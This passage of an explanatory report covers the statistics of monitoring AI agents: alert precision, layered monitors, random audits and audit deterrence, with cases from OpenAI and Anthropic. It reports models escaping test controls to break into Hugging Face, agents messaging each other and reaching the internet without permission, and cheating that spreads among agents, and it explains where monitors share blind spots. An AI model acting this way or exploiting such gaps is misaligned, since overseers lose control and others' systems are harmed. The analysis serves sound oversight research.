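A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, and compares it with treating everyone and treating no one, which for a monitor means reading every session or none. For the example monitor at a base rate of 0.001%, a threshold probability of 0.02% makes 10,000 false alarms as bad as two missed failures, so reading the alerts has a net benefit of seven failures per million sessions. Reading nothing has a net benefit of zero, and reading everything has one of −190. At a threshold probability of 0.4%, the false alarms are as bad as 40 missed failures, so reading nothing is best. The monitor's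 curve crosses zero at a threshold probability of 0.09%, which equals its precision.

The curve can show that a disagreement about losses does not affect the choice of policy. With $20 reviews, reading the alerts is the best of the three policies whenever catching a failure averts between about $22,000 and $20 million. Two managers whose estimates differ a hundredfold could therefore both want the same alerts read. They would still disagree about where to set the monitor's threshold, since that choice depends on the precision of the last alert.

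In medicine the thresholds are much higher. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* plots decision curves for programs that screen for opioid misuse, using thresholds from 5% to 50%. Even the lowest of these is 250 times the 0.02% threshold in the example. To apply the 0.02% threshold to individual sessions, a company needs a monitor that can distinguish a 0.01% chance of failure from a 0.05% chance, and it must check many thousands of sessions to find out whether its monitor can do this.

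### When a program acts on the alert

Much lower precision is acceptable when a person reads the alert than when a program acts on it immediately, because interrupting a harmless session can damage it and reading it doesn't. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, measured this damage in four small open models that solved maths problems step by step and rated their own confidence after each step. Theron cut off some solutions just after the first wrong step and others while they still had no errors, replaced the model's rating with 10% or 95%, and let the model continue.

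With a low rating after a wrong step, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 20.8% of attempts, compared with 10.6% after a high rating. After a sound step, the low rating reduced its success from 81.8% to 68.8%. A correct warning therefore gained about 10 percentage points and a false one cost 13. Theron calculates the break-even precision as

harm of a false warning ÷ (benefit of a correct warning + harm of a false warning)

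Break-even precision for this model is 13.0 ÷ (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. When the instructions also told the model to recheck its work after any low rating, both effects grew and break-even precision rose to 59%. It ranged from 20.5% to 81.4% across the four models, though the lowest figure depends on an estimate of harm that was not statistically significant.

The required precision is so high because the benefit of a correct warning is about the same size as the harm of a false one. A warned model often fails to repair its mistake, and it often abandons correct reasoning. In the earlier example, by contrast, the loss averted was 5,000 times the cost of a review. To reach 56% precision at a base rate of 0.001%, the monitor in that example could raise only seven false alarms per million sessions. Its actual false alarm rate of 1% is about 1,400 times higher.

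Theron's formula gives equal weight to spoiling a right answer and failing to correct a wrong one. That is reasonable for maths problems but not for a model about to delete a company's database. If correcting a wrong answer mattered ten times as much as spoiling a right one, the 56% would fall to about 11%. A gentler intervention, such as asking a person for permission, would lower it further. The figures also apply only if the monitor flags the exact step where the error occurs.

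Other experiments show that an automatic system can spoil correct answers when it intervenes too readily. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a monitor that checks compressed models as they reason. With a badly chosen baseline, it raised an alarm on 93% to 95% of outputs, and acting on those alarms spoiled between four and seven correct answers. Recalibration raised its precision to about 60%, where 38% of outputs were bad. A more selective system, described in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026), corrected 25 more answers than it spoiled over three runs of a maths test. Errors were common on both tests, which makes high precision far easier to reach than when failures are rare.

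### Losses that are hard to price

The weakest point of the cost-based rule is that it needs an estimate of the loss averted. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, which applies decision curves to radiotherapy, acknowledges that the gains and losses are unknown in most applications. Doctors can at least count deaths in a trial, but an AI company has few records of what happens after a model misuses a password, and the loss could range from nothing to the whole business.

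Anyone who wants more monitoring can justify any number of alarms by guessing a large enough loss from a missed failure. If catching a failure averts $1 billion, the break-even probability is 1 in 50 million. Even sessions that the monitor passes have a higher chance of failure than that, so the company should spend about $20 million a week reading all million sessions and would not need the monitor.

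A company can average the loss over all the failures that reviewers would catch, most of which are minor. If one in 100,000 would lead to a $1 billion disaster that a review could prevent, that risk adds $10,000 to the average value of catching a failure. The company should also compare reviewing with other ways to spend the money, such as taking away the model's access to passwords it doesn't need. But nobody knows whether one failure in a thousand or one in a billion would end in disaster, and the best threshold is very different in those two cases. It is safer to set separate thresholds for different kinds of session, with a very low one only where the model has the access to do great harm, than to apply one very low threshold to all of them.

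The rule also treats every false alarm as costing the same $20, however many came before it. In the fable, tolerating 99 false alarms makes sense only if the villagers still come when the hundredth alarm is real. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) studies this problem in weather warnings. The standard calculation compares the cost of taking precautions with the loss from a storm. The paper adds the assumption that fewer people comply with warnings as false alarms become more common, so the forecaster's threshold affects both how many storms get a warning and how many people respond.

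The same change can reverse the advice about the middle-scoring alerts in the earlier table. With a loss of $100,000, each seemed worth reading because a $20 review averted an expected loss of $60. But suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the real failures they open when they read only the 1,000 high-scoring alerts, and 60% when they also read the 3,000 middle-scoring ones. They would find 6.3 failures a week by reading only the high-scoring alerts, but 5.3 by reading both groups. The extra 3,000 reviews would cost $60,000 and leave more failures undetected. If attention falls that steeply, the best threshold is higher than the simple rule implies, even when a miss is very costly.

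## The case for several layers of checking before a person is called

Reviewers pay less attention when almost every alert they open is harmless, so one remedy is to have programs screen the alerts first. The company sets a low threshold so that its monitor catches nearly every failure, and a second program, more expensive to run, checks each alert before a person sees it. Doctors do something similar when they follow a blood test with a scan. If this works for AI models, the company no longer has to choose between missing failures and overloading its reviewers with false alarms. It works only if the later programs do not repeat the monitor's mistakes.

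### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Suppose sessions pass through three layers of checking. Each layer after the first checks only what the previous one flagged, and a session reaches a person only if all three flag it. Each layer flags 95% of the failures and 5% of the harmless sessions it checks, a likelihood ratio of 19. Each is therefore a much weaker monitor than the one in the earlier tables, which had a ratio of 90.

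If the layers' errors are independent, a harmless session that fooled the first layer is no more likely than any other to fool the second. The likelihood ratios then multiply:

odds after three alerts = odds before × 19 × 19 × 19

The three layers' likelihood ratios multiply to 6,859. At a base rate of 0.01%, this raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 6,859:9,999, so about 41% of the alerts that reach a person are real, compared with 0.9% for the single monitor. Sensitivity multiplies too, so three layers that each catch 95% of failures together catch about 86%.

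Now suppose the errors are not independent, and the second and third layers each pass half of the false alarms they receive. With a million sessions a week, of which 100 contain a failure, the two cases compare like this:

| Layers passed | Failures left | False alarms left if errors are independent | Precision | False alarms left if half survive each later layer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
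| One | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| Two | 90 | 2,500 | 3.5% | 24,998 | 0.36% |
| Three | 86 | 125 | 41% | 12,499 | 0.7% |

In the first case, people read about 211 alerts a week, which at 15 minutes each is a little more than one full-time job. In the second, they read about 12,600, which takes 79 reviewers, more than the single monitor required.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference, because the second layer could have a false-alarm rate of 5% on ordinary harmless sessions in both cases. The combined false-alarm rate depends on how often the second layer flags harmless sessions that the first layer has already flagged, which is 5% of the time in one case and 50% in the other. Anyone who builds such a system has to test each later layer on the sessions that the previous layer flagged.

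### Why a second reading may add little

A 50% pass rate is an invented figure, but an example shows how two monitors can make the same error. Suppose an engineer asks a model to check whether the company's stored passwords are easy to guess. The record shows the model opening a file of passwords and running a program on them. A cheap monitor flags the session, and a better model reading the same record may well flag it too, because the session looks like a break-in. If the engineer got permission in a meeting, even a careful reading of the record won't reveal it.

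Checking the permission records or messaging the engineer would settle the matter at once. A later layer is most useful when it examines different evidence from the earlier ones. Using more computing power on the same evidence helps if the first layer analyzed it poorly or had access to only part of the session, but not if the evidence itself is misleading.

Shared errors do less harm to sensitivity. If the failures that the first layer catches are the obvious ones, the later layers will probably catch nearly all of them too, and overall sensitivity will be closer to 95% than to 86%. The failures that the first layer misses never reach the later layers, whether or not the layers share errors.

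### What the layers cost to run

Suppose the first layer costs almost nothing, the second costs 10 cents a session, the third costs $2, and a person's review still costs $20. If the layers' errors are independent, the layered system costs about $14,400 a week and finds 86 failures, or roughly $170 per failure. Reading every alert from the single monitor costs about $202,000 and finds 90, or $2,240 per failure. If the layers share errors as in the table, the layered system costs $307,000, or about $3,600 per failure. Most of that money pays people to read false alarms that the two additional layers failed to remove.

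When the later layers work well, the first layer's threshold should be lower than it would be if people read its alerts directly. Lowering it so that the first layer catches 99% of failures and flags 15% of harmless sessions would add about $25,000 a week to the cost of the later layers and find between three and four more failures. That is about $7,000 for each additional failure, which is worth spending if catching a failure saves $100,000, but not if it saves $5,000.

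Adding layers can also offset the loss of precision as the model improves, though only for a while. An independent layer with a ratio of 19 offsets a 19-fold fall in the failure rate. At a base rate of 0.001%, precision after three such layers is about 6%, and a fourth would raise it to 57% while cutting sensitivity to 81%. A layer that passes half of the earlier false alarms has a ratio of only 1.9, so it does not quite offset a twofold fall. A company would need three or four of these weaker layers for each tenfold fall in its model's failure rate.

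### OpenAI's monitors, March to October 2026

OpenAI has moved from one automated reader to several within a year. In March, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking was reviewing the company's internal coding agents after each session. It analysed their tool use and reasoning (the text a model writes as it works through a task) and sent suspicious cases to people. Over five months it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them set off by staff deliberately testing it. It raised none at the highest severity.

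These numbers set an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, because a monitor cannot raise more false alarms than alerts. Fewer than one session in 10,000 led to a moderate alert, so the false-alarm rate at that level was below 0.01%, a hundredth of the rate in the running example. A single capable monitor can evidently raise very few alerts, but the alert count doesn't show how many failures it missed. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged everything its employees had flagged independently. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

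Then in July, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's reasoning monitors were not running on those tests. Because the first layer never received these sessions, adding more layers after it would not have helped.

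OpenAI extended its monitoring and rebuilt it in the stages described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026). Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which read a model's internal activity, as the classifier in Raghav's experiment did. Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, Layer 2 is an investigative agent, and Layer 3 is an automated investigation. People respond to whatever remains after these layers.

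An earlier account, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), explains why the checks run in this order. The probes use little enough computing power to run on every token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces. They pass possible problems to investigators that use progressively more computing power. The investigators examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI said monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

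The first layer also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not find suspicious. In the running example, with a first layer that flags 5% of harmless sessions, this would nearly double the number of sessions the reviewer reads each week, from about 50,000 to 97,600. It would recover only one in twenty of the failures that the probes missed, or about one a month. The random sample is mainly useful for measuring how much the probes miss, which can't be done from their alerts alone.

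### How well the new system did in tests

OpenAI tested the system on records of past incidents. It flagged 79.6% of them as urgent, and 90.3% when ordinary security alerts were included, so about one incident in ten produced neither. The results depended heavily on the reviewer model. The share flagged as urgent was 20.4% with one reviewer, 63.4% with another, and 79.6% with the best. When a weak reviewer in the middle of a series dismisses incidents that good probes caught, the investigators never see them.

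All four percentages are consistent with a set of 93 incidents. If the test was that size, chance alone means the true rate of urgent flags could be anywhere between about 70% and 87%. Any test of this type also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed, because somebody or something has to notice an incident before it can enter the records. The monitors probably do worse on those failures.

OpenAI also ran its monitors over the records of the Hugging Face incident. It concluded that the system deployed by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The alert that led to the discovery actually came on July 19th, eight days after the break-in began. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at recognising this type of behaviour, so the test is stronger evidence that the monitor would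 catch a similar incident than that it would catch a new kind.

A replay of a known incident also leaves out the other alerts that responders would have received that week. The page about Hugging Face would have arrived equally early whether they received three other alerts or three thousand, but they would have been less likely to read it carefully among three thousand. The tests on past incidents have the same limit because they measure only sensitivity. OpenAI's August account of the design gives response times and computing costs but no alert volumes or false-alarm rate, so it does not show whether the new layers are closer to the 41% case or the 0.7% case.

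### Anthropic's staged classifiers

Anthropic has published a false-alarm figure for a layered system of its own, which screens conversations for misuse. The system looks for harmful answers to users' requests and blocks them without waiting for a person. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes two stages. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic, and a second one, which uses more compute, examines only the suspicious exchanges. The second classifier reads each response together with the conversation that led to it, whereas the previous generation of classifiers examined outputs in isolation.

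The new system refused 0.05% of production traffic. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* reports that the previous version's false-positive rate was 0.38% and that the first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 go to the second stage and 500 end in a refusal. The second stage clears 99% of what it receives, far more than the half in the pessimistic example, which suggests that the two stages make rather different mistakes.

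The two stages use different evidence. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first is a probe that reads the internal activity of Anthropic's model Claude, and the second reads the text of the exchange. United Nations University notes that combining the probe with a small classifier worked better than using a larger, more expensive classifier alone. Of the findings here, this one best supports the idea that adding a different kind of evidence can help more than further reading of the text.

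The system also uses the probe's score in the final decision, giving it 55% of the weight and the second classifier's score 45%. An exchange that barely crossed the probe's threshold therefore needs a higher score from the classifier before the system refuses it. A strict series, in which each layer outputs only yes or no, loses the information about how far the exchange crossed the threshold.

Anthropic puts the additional computing at about 1%, compared with OpenAI's 20%. The figures cover different work, since Anthropic's classifiers check exchanges for misuse, while OpenAI's investigators have to reconstruct what an agent did over a long task.

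Even with a refusal rate of 0.05%, at most 2% of refusals could be correct if one exchange in 100,000 were real misuse. The average rate also doesn't show whose questions are refused. If biology made up 1% of traffic and received all the refusals, the model would refuse 5% of biology questions.

Anthropic seems to have had a problem like this. In August 2026 it cut the biology blocks on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept its restrictions on dual-use work, which can serve both medicine and weapons, in fields such as virology and toxicology. Even with staged classifiers, the company still had to decide how many harmless questions it was willing to block.

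### Failures dropped along the way

Every layer that removes false alarms can also remove real failures without anyone noticing. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of test attacks and two later filters each keep 90% of the attacks they receive. Only 77% of the attacks then reach a person. If the person recognises 80% of those, the whole system catches 62% of attacks, though the company could truthfully publish the monitor's 95% rate.

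GovAI found this gap in Anthropic's reports on monitoring its internal agents. Anthropic gave the share of synthetic attacks (records written to resemble harmful conduct) that its monitors flagged, but not the share that got through the later filters to human review. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share that reaches human reviewers, the share that those reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It adds that these figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

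People can also notice a failure and not escalate it. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's internal teams noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The finding went no further, and the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the behavior was.

### Delay

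Each layer of checking takes time, and a model can do a lot of harm in the meantime. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour may therefore pass between detection and the pause.

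A model may be able to delete a database within an hour, even though an hour is short compared with the eight days of July. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for outside developers, warns that its checks run alongside the agent's work, so an action may be complete before the system flags it, and stopping the conversation does not undo what the agent has done. If only $40,000 of a $100,000 loss can still be prevented when a person opens the alert, the break-even precision for a $20 review rises from 0.02% to 0.05%.

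The rule about pausing also makes false alarms more disruptive. Responders must stop the work when they are unsure, which is sensible if the alternative is another break-in, but each mistaken pause can delay an expensive training run. Suppose every alert in the three-layer example fell under this rule and responders could clear 90% of false alarms in time to avoid a pause. They would still pause harmless work about a dozen times a week with independent errors and 1,250 times with the shared errors, at which point the company would soon abandon the rule. A strict response to urgent alerts is practical only if the earlier layers have made those alerts rare.

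### Blind spots that the layers share

The independence assumption is also wrong if every layer misses the same type of failure. Suppose one failure in ten is of a type that no layer recognises. The system can then catch at most 90% of failures, however many similar layers the company adds. Its precision will not reveal the problem, because those failures never become alerts.

Monitors that read text are especially likely to share blind spots. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), one AI model typically monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI's tests indicate that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, every layer that depends on it gets worse at the same time.

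Probes offer some protection because they do not depend on what the model writes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task) and describes probes that detect it. But when checks run in series, the later layers that read text may dismiss a probe's alert if the written record looks innocent, even when that alert was the only correct warning. A company can guard against this by sending the strongest probe alerts directly to a person, though this will also cause some additional false alarms.

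OpenAI's random 5% has a similar limitation. It gives the reviewer some sessions that the probes passed, but the reviewer can report only the failures it recognises. To find failures that all the programs miss, a person has to read some of the sessions that none of them flagged.

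## The case for random audits

Reviewers who pick unflagged sessions that look suspicious will tend to repeat the monitor's mistakes. In a random audit, the company draws sessions by chance, whether or not the monitor flagged them, so every failure has a known chance of reaching a reviewer. The share of failures in the sample estimates the base rate, including failures the monitor misses.

Alerts alone are not enough to estimate how often a model fails. If reviewers find half as many real failures among the alerts as they did a month ago, the model may be failing half as often, or it may be failing in ways the monitor does not recognise. Reviewers can distinguish these cases with a random sample, but it has to be large.

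### How many sessions to read

If failures are independent, the chance that n randomly chosen sessions contain none is (1 − base rate)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, that figure must be no more than 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − base rate)

| Base rate | Sessions to read | Hours at 15 minutes each | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 75 | $6,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 | $60,000 |
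| 0.01% | 29,956 | 7,489 | $600,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 74,893 | $6 million |

Random audits therefore also take ten times as much work each time the model's failure rate falls tenfold. They can't replace alerts for catching failures, because reading the example monitor's alerts finds rare failures up to 90 times faster.

Audits do have one advantage in workload, because the sample size they need depends on the base rate and hardly at all on traffic. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 3,000 sessions are enough whether the company runs a million sessions a week or a hundred million. The number of false alarms, by contrast, grows in proportion to traffic.

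When an audit finds nothing, the same equation gives the highest base rate that is still plausible. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − base rate) ≈ −base rate when failures are rare, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 3,000 clean sessions, the company can be fairly confident that the base rate is below 0.1%, but it can't conclude that the model never fails. At 99% confidence, the upper limit is about 4.6 ÷ n.

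Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The main caution about the rule also comes from medicine. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the failures they open, 3,000 clean reviews put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.125% instead of 0.1%, and nothing in the audit results shows that the reviewers are missing failures.

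Measuring the failure rate also takes many more sessions than finding one failure, because the relative uncertainty of the estimate depends on the number of failures found. With three failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to nearly three times the estimate. With 100, it is probably within 20% of the estimate. At a base rate of 0.01%, finding 100 failures means reading about a million sessions, the company's entire weekly traffic. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes the same weakness in random sampling, which is unbiased but gives widely varying results when defects are rare. The usual remedy is to use the monitor's scores to guide where auditors look, while still choosing individual sessions at random.

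### Auditing flagged and unflagged sessions separately

Suppose the monitor flags 10,000 of the week's million sessions. The company draws one sample from the flagged sessions and another from the rest, instead of a single sample from the whole million.

| Group | Sessions | Audited | Failures found | Failures in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 2,000 | 180 | about 900 |
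| Not flagged | 990,000 | 3,000 | 0 | up to 990 |

Of the flagged sessions audited, 9% contain a failure, so about 900 of all flagged sessions do, give or take 110. None of the 3,000 unflagged sessions audited contains a failure, so by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the 990,000 unflagged sessions, or 990, could contain one. The base rate is therefore between 0.09% and 0.19%. The monitor's sensitivity could be anywhere from 48% (900 ÷ (900 + 990)) to nearly 100%. After 1,250 hours of reading, the company still cannot rule out that its monitor misses more than half of all failures.

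The uncertainty comes from the size of the unflagged group, where each audited session represents 330 sessions. If the auditors had found one failure there, the estimate of missed failures would have risen from zero to 330, and estimated sensitivity would have dropped to 73%.

To show that the monitor's sensitivity is at least 90%, the company would have to show that no more than 100 failures went unflagged. That would mean reading about 29,700 unflagged sessions, which would take about 7,400 hours, and finding no failures. A monitor with exactly 90% sensitivity would pass this test only one time in twenty, because the sample would contain three failures on average. A monitor with 99% sensitivity would pass about three times in four. Certifying even a good monitor therefore takes a lot of reading, and the amount grows as the model improves and failures become rarer.

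Splitting the sample is still much better than drawing a single random sample of 5,000 sessions. That sample would contain about 50 flagged sessions and four or five failures in all, too few to learn much about either group.

Some systems already review both flagged activity and a random sample of the rest. OpenAI's probes pass on a random 5% of the activity they did not flag, although a program reads it first. In a study of cheating among AI agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used an automatic detector to flag suspected cheats, then had other AI models read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest. In the first experiment, 78% of the detector's flags were correct. After Vaid revised the detector, more than 99% were correct in the next six experiments.

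### How to divide the audits

The split of 2,000 and 3,000 was arbitrary. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 how to divide a fixed number of observations between groups so that the estimate of the total is as precise as possible. For yes-or-no outcomes such as failures, his rule is

audits in a group ∝ sessions in the group × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate))

The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much sessions in the group differ from one another. A group needs more audits if it is large or if its outcomes are mixed. Here is how the rule would divide 5,000 audits, given a failure rate of 9% among flagged sessions:

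| Failure rate among unflagged sessions | Missed failures | Audits of flagged sessions | Audits of unflagged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 2,390 | 2,610 |
| 0.01% | 99 | 1,120 | 3,880 |
| 0.1% | 990 | 420 | 4,580 |

The original split would have been ideal if the monitor had missed only about 19 failures, a sensitivity of 98%. A company that doubts its monitor is that good should move some audits to unflagged sessions.

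The rule requires the failure rates that the audit is supposed to measure. A common solution is to run a small pilot audit first and use its results. But if the pilot finds no failures among the unflagged sessions, their estimated standard deviation is zero and the rule assigns them no further audits, even though they may still contain failures. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which deals with checking the answers of language models, avoids this problem by adding half a failure to the failure count and one to the sample size. With no failures in 3,000 unflagged sessions, the estimated failure rate becomes 0.5 ÷ 3,001, or about 0.017%, and the next 5,000 audits should include about 920 flagged sessions and 4,080 unflagged ones.

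Its pilots used only ten cases per group, which is far too few when failures are rare. If ten unflagged sessions had no failures, the working estimate of that group's failure rate would be 4.5%, and the rule would then assign about 98% of the audits to that group.

Neyman's rule is also only for estimating the total number of failures. A team looking for examples of failures to fix should read flagged sessions, where it finds one in every eleven reviews, while a team that wants to know what the monitor misses should use nearly all its reviews on unflagged sessions.

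A company can use more than two groups. It might separate the unflagged sessions with scores just below the threshold, or those in which the model could reach customer data. In the extreme case, called importance sampling, each session has its own chance of selection based on its score, and failures count for more when they come from sessions that were less likely to be selected. Badly calibrated scores can make the resulting estimate unreliable. A failure found in a session with a one-in-10,000 chance of selection counts as 10,000 failures and outweighs the rest of the estimate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* therefore recommends fixed groups, with importance sampling only inside each one.

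### Estimating the base rate from the flags alone

Since audits are so expensive, it is tempting to work out the base rate from the number of alerts. The flag rate, meaning the share of all sessions that the monitor flags, mixes real alerts with false ones in known proportions:

flag rate = (base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Solving for the base rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

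base rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for AI models that grade other models' answers, and it works well when the thing being counted is common. The example monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If it flags 1.89% of sessions, the estimate is 0.89 ÷ 89, or 1%, which is correct. If the company had mistakenly believed the false-alarm rate was 1.01%, its estimate would have been 0.99%, a negligible error.

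At a base rate of 0.01%, the monitor flags 1.0089% of sessions, and nearly all of those are false alarms. The formula again gives the right base rate if the false-alarm rate is entered as exactly 1%. Entering 0.99% gives 0.021%, about twice the true rate, and entering 1.01% gives a negative number. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point would require running the monitor on about 3.8 million sessions known to be harmless, which is more work than reading 30,000 random sessions.

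A weekly estimate would be unreliable even if the false-alarm rate were known exactly. The monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms a week, and by chance alone that number can easily be 200 higher or lower, which is more than twice the week's 90 real alerts.

In practice, analysts set negative estimates to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a program that judged whether pairs drawn from different reviewers' reports on a scientific paper were similar. The program had wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so any flag rate below 3.2% became an estimate of zero. Three errors in 94 are consistent with a true false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%. A reader could easily take a zero obtained this way as evidence that there were no similar pairs, when it means only that the method could not detect any.

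A monitor with low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that checked agents handling customers' transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known error patterns. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, which left no signal from which a correction could recover the base rate. If such a judge flagged one case in ten, the true defect rate could be between 29% and 56%, according to a calculation the paper offers only as a rough illustration.

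The formula also assumes that the monitor's error rates in real traffic match those its developers measured in tests. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that this assumption fails if the riskiest or most widely seen material is also the hardest to classify. For rare failures, the Rogan-Gladen correction therefore needs to be supported by an audit of real traffic, and a company that has done such an audit can usually estimate the base rate directly from it.

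### When failures come in clusters

All the sample sizes so far assume that failures in different sessions are independent. When agents work together, their failures can be far from independent. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round.

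Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

An auditor who reads 20 sessions from one such team learns much less than one who reads a session from each of 20 teams. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

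design effect = 1 + (sessions read per cluster − 1) × correlation within clusters

effective sample = sessions read ÷ design effect

Vaid's percentages can illustrate the size of the loss. Suppose that agents work in separate teams of 20, and that 44% of agents cheat in the one team in ten where cheating has taken hold, compared with 2% elsewhere. Overall, 6.2% of agents cheat, and the correlation within teams is about 0.27. If the company audits 150 whole teams, or 3,000 sessions, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.27, or a little over 6, so the audit is about as precise as one of 485 independent sessions. An analyst who ignored the clustering would estimate that between 5.3% and 7.1% of agents cheat, but accounting for it widens the range to about 4% to 8%.

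The loss can be worse when failures are rare. If a whole team fails whenever one of its members does, reading 20 sessions from the team is no better than reading one. The 3,000 clean sessions then amount to 150 clean teams, and the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 2% instead of 0.1%.

The simplest remedy is to draw individual sessions from across the whole week, so that few come from the same team. This gives a sound estimate for that week, but it doesn't predict the next week's rate, which depends on whether another outbreak starts. A clean record can also be misleading. In Vaid's networks, all 3,055 agents working on one programming problem (counting each agent once per round) followed the rules. The rule of three would put the rate of cheating below 0.1%, but on another problem in the same experiment the rate reached 30%. Because the clean results all came from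 a single problem, they are weak evidence about any other.

The correlation also depends on the model. Most of Vaid's experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which readily copied a teammate's cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. A company therefore has to estimate the correlation from its own agents.

Clustering helps auditors find more failures once they have found one. In Vaid's networks, agents with a cheating neighbour were 22 times as likely to cheat as those without one, so when an audit finds a failure, auditors should read the connected sessions next. The company must leave these sessions out of its estimate of the base rate because it did not choose them at random.

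### Can rare audits deter?

The audits described so far only measure what a model does. With people, the prospect of an audit also changes behaviour, so a tax authority can inspect only a small fraction of returns. The economist Gary Becker explained the logic in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). An offence stops being worthwhile when the expected penalty, the chance of punishment times its size, exceeds the gain. An authority can therefore inspect rarely if it punishes heavily.

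Random audits backed by large penalties might keep an AI model's failure rate low even if they are too rare to measure it. Gans and Holden (2026) examine this idea in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, using a mathematical model of an agent that can act without authorisation and spend effort hiding it. Large fines stop working on people who cannot pay them, but a company that trains an AI model writes the training objective, so it can make the penalty as large as it likes.

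Gans and Holden show that rare random audits can deter every type of agent, but only under three conditions. Evidence of a violation must survive the agent's attempts to hide it. The agent must be unable to find out before it acts whether it will be audited. And the penalty must be able to exceed the loss of credit for the task.

A simplified example shows why the penalty matters so much. An agent faces a task with no legitimate solution. It earns 1 point if it succeeds by unauthorised means, and nothing if it stops. If an audit catches it, it loses the point and pays a further penalty. Cheating is worse than stopping when

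chance of getting caught > 1 ÷ (1 + penalty)

With a penalty of 99 points, a 1% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. If auditors recognise only half of the violations they examine, the company has to audit a little over 2% of tasks. With no penalty beyond losing the task's points, cheating is never worse than stopping, however many tasks are audited, because the chance of being caught would have to exceed 100%. Giving half a point for an honest report that the task is impossible would halve the audit rate needed with the 99-point penalty.

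According to Gans and Holden, this is roughly what went wrong before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved most of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. The scoring gave credit only for a correct answer, and the worst the agents expected was disqualification, which would take away no more than that credit. OpenAI had also fixed its scoring method in advance, so the agents stood to gain by finding out what it was. Evidence of the main violation survived, but the conditions on the size of the penalty and the timing of the draw were not met, and OpenAI controlled both.

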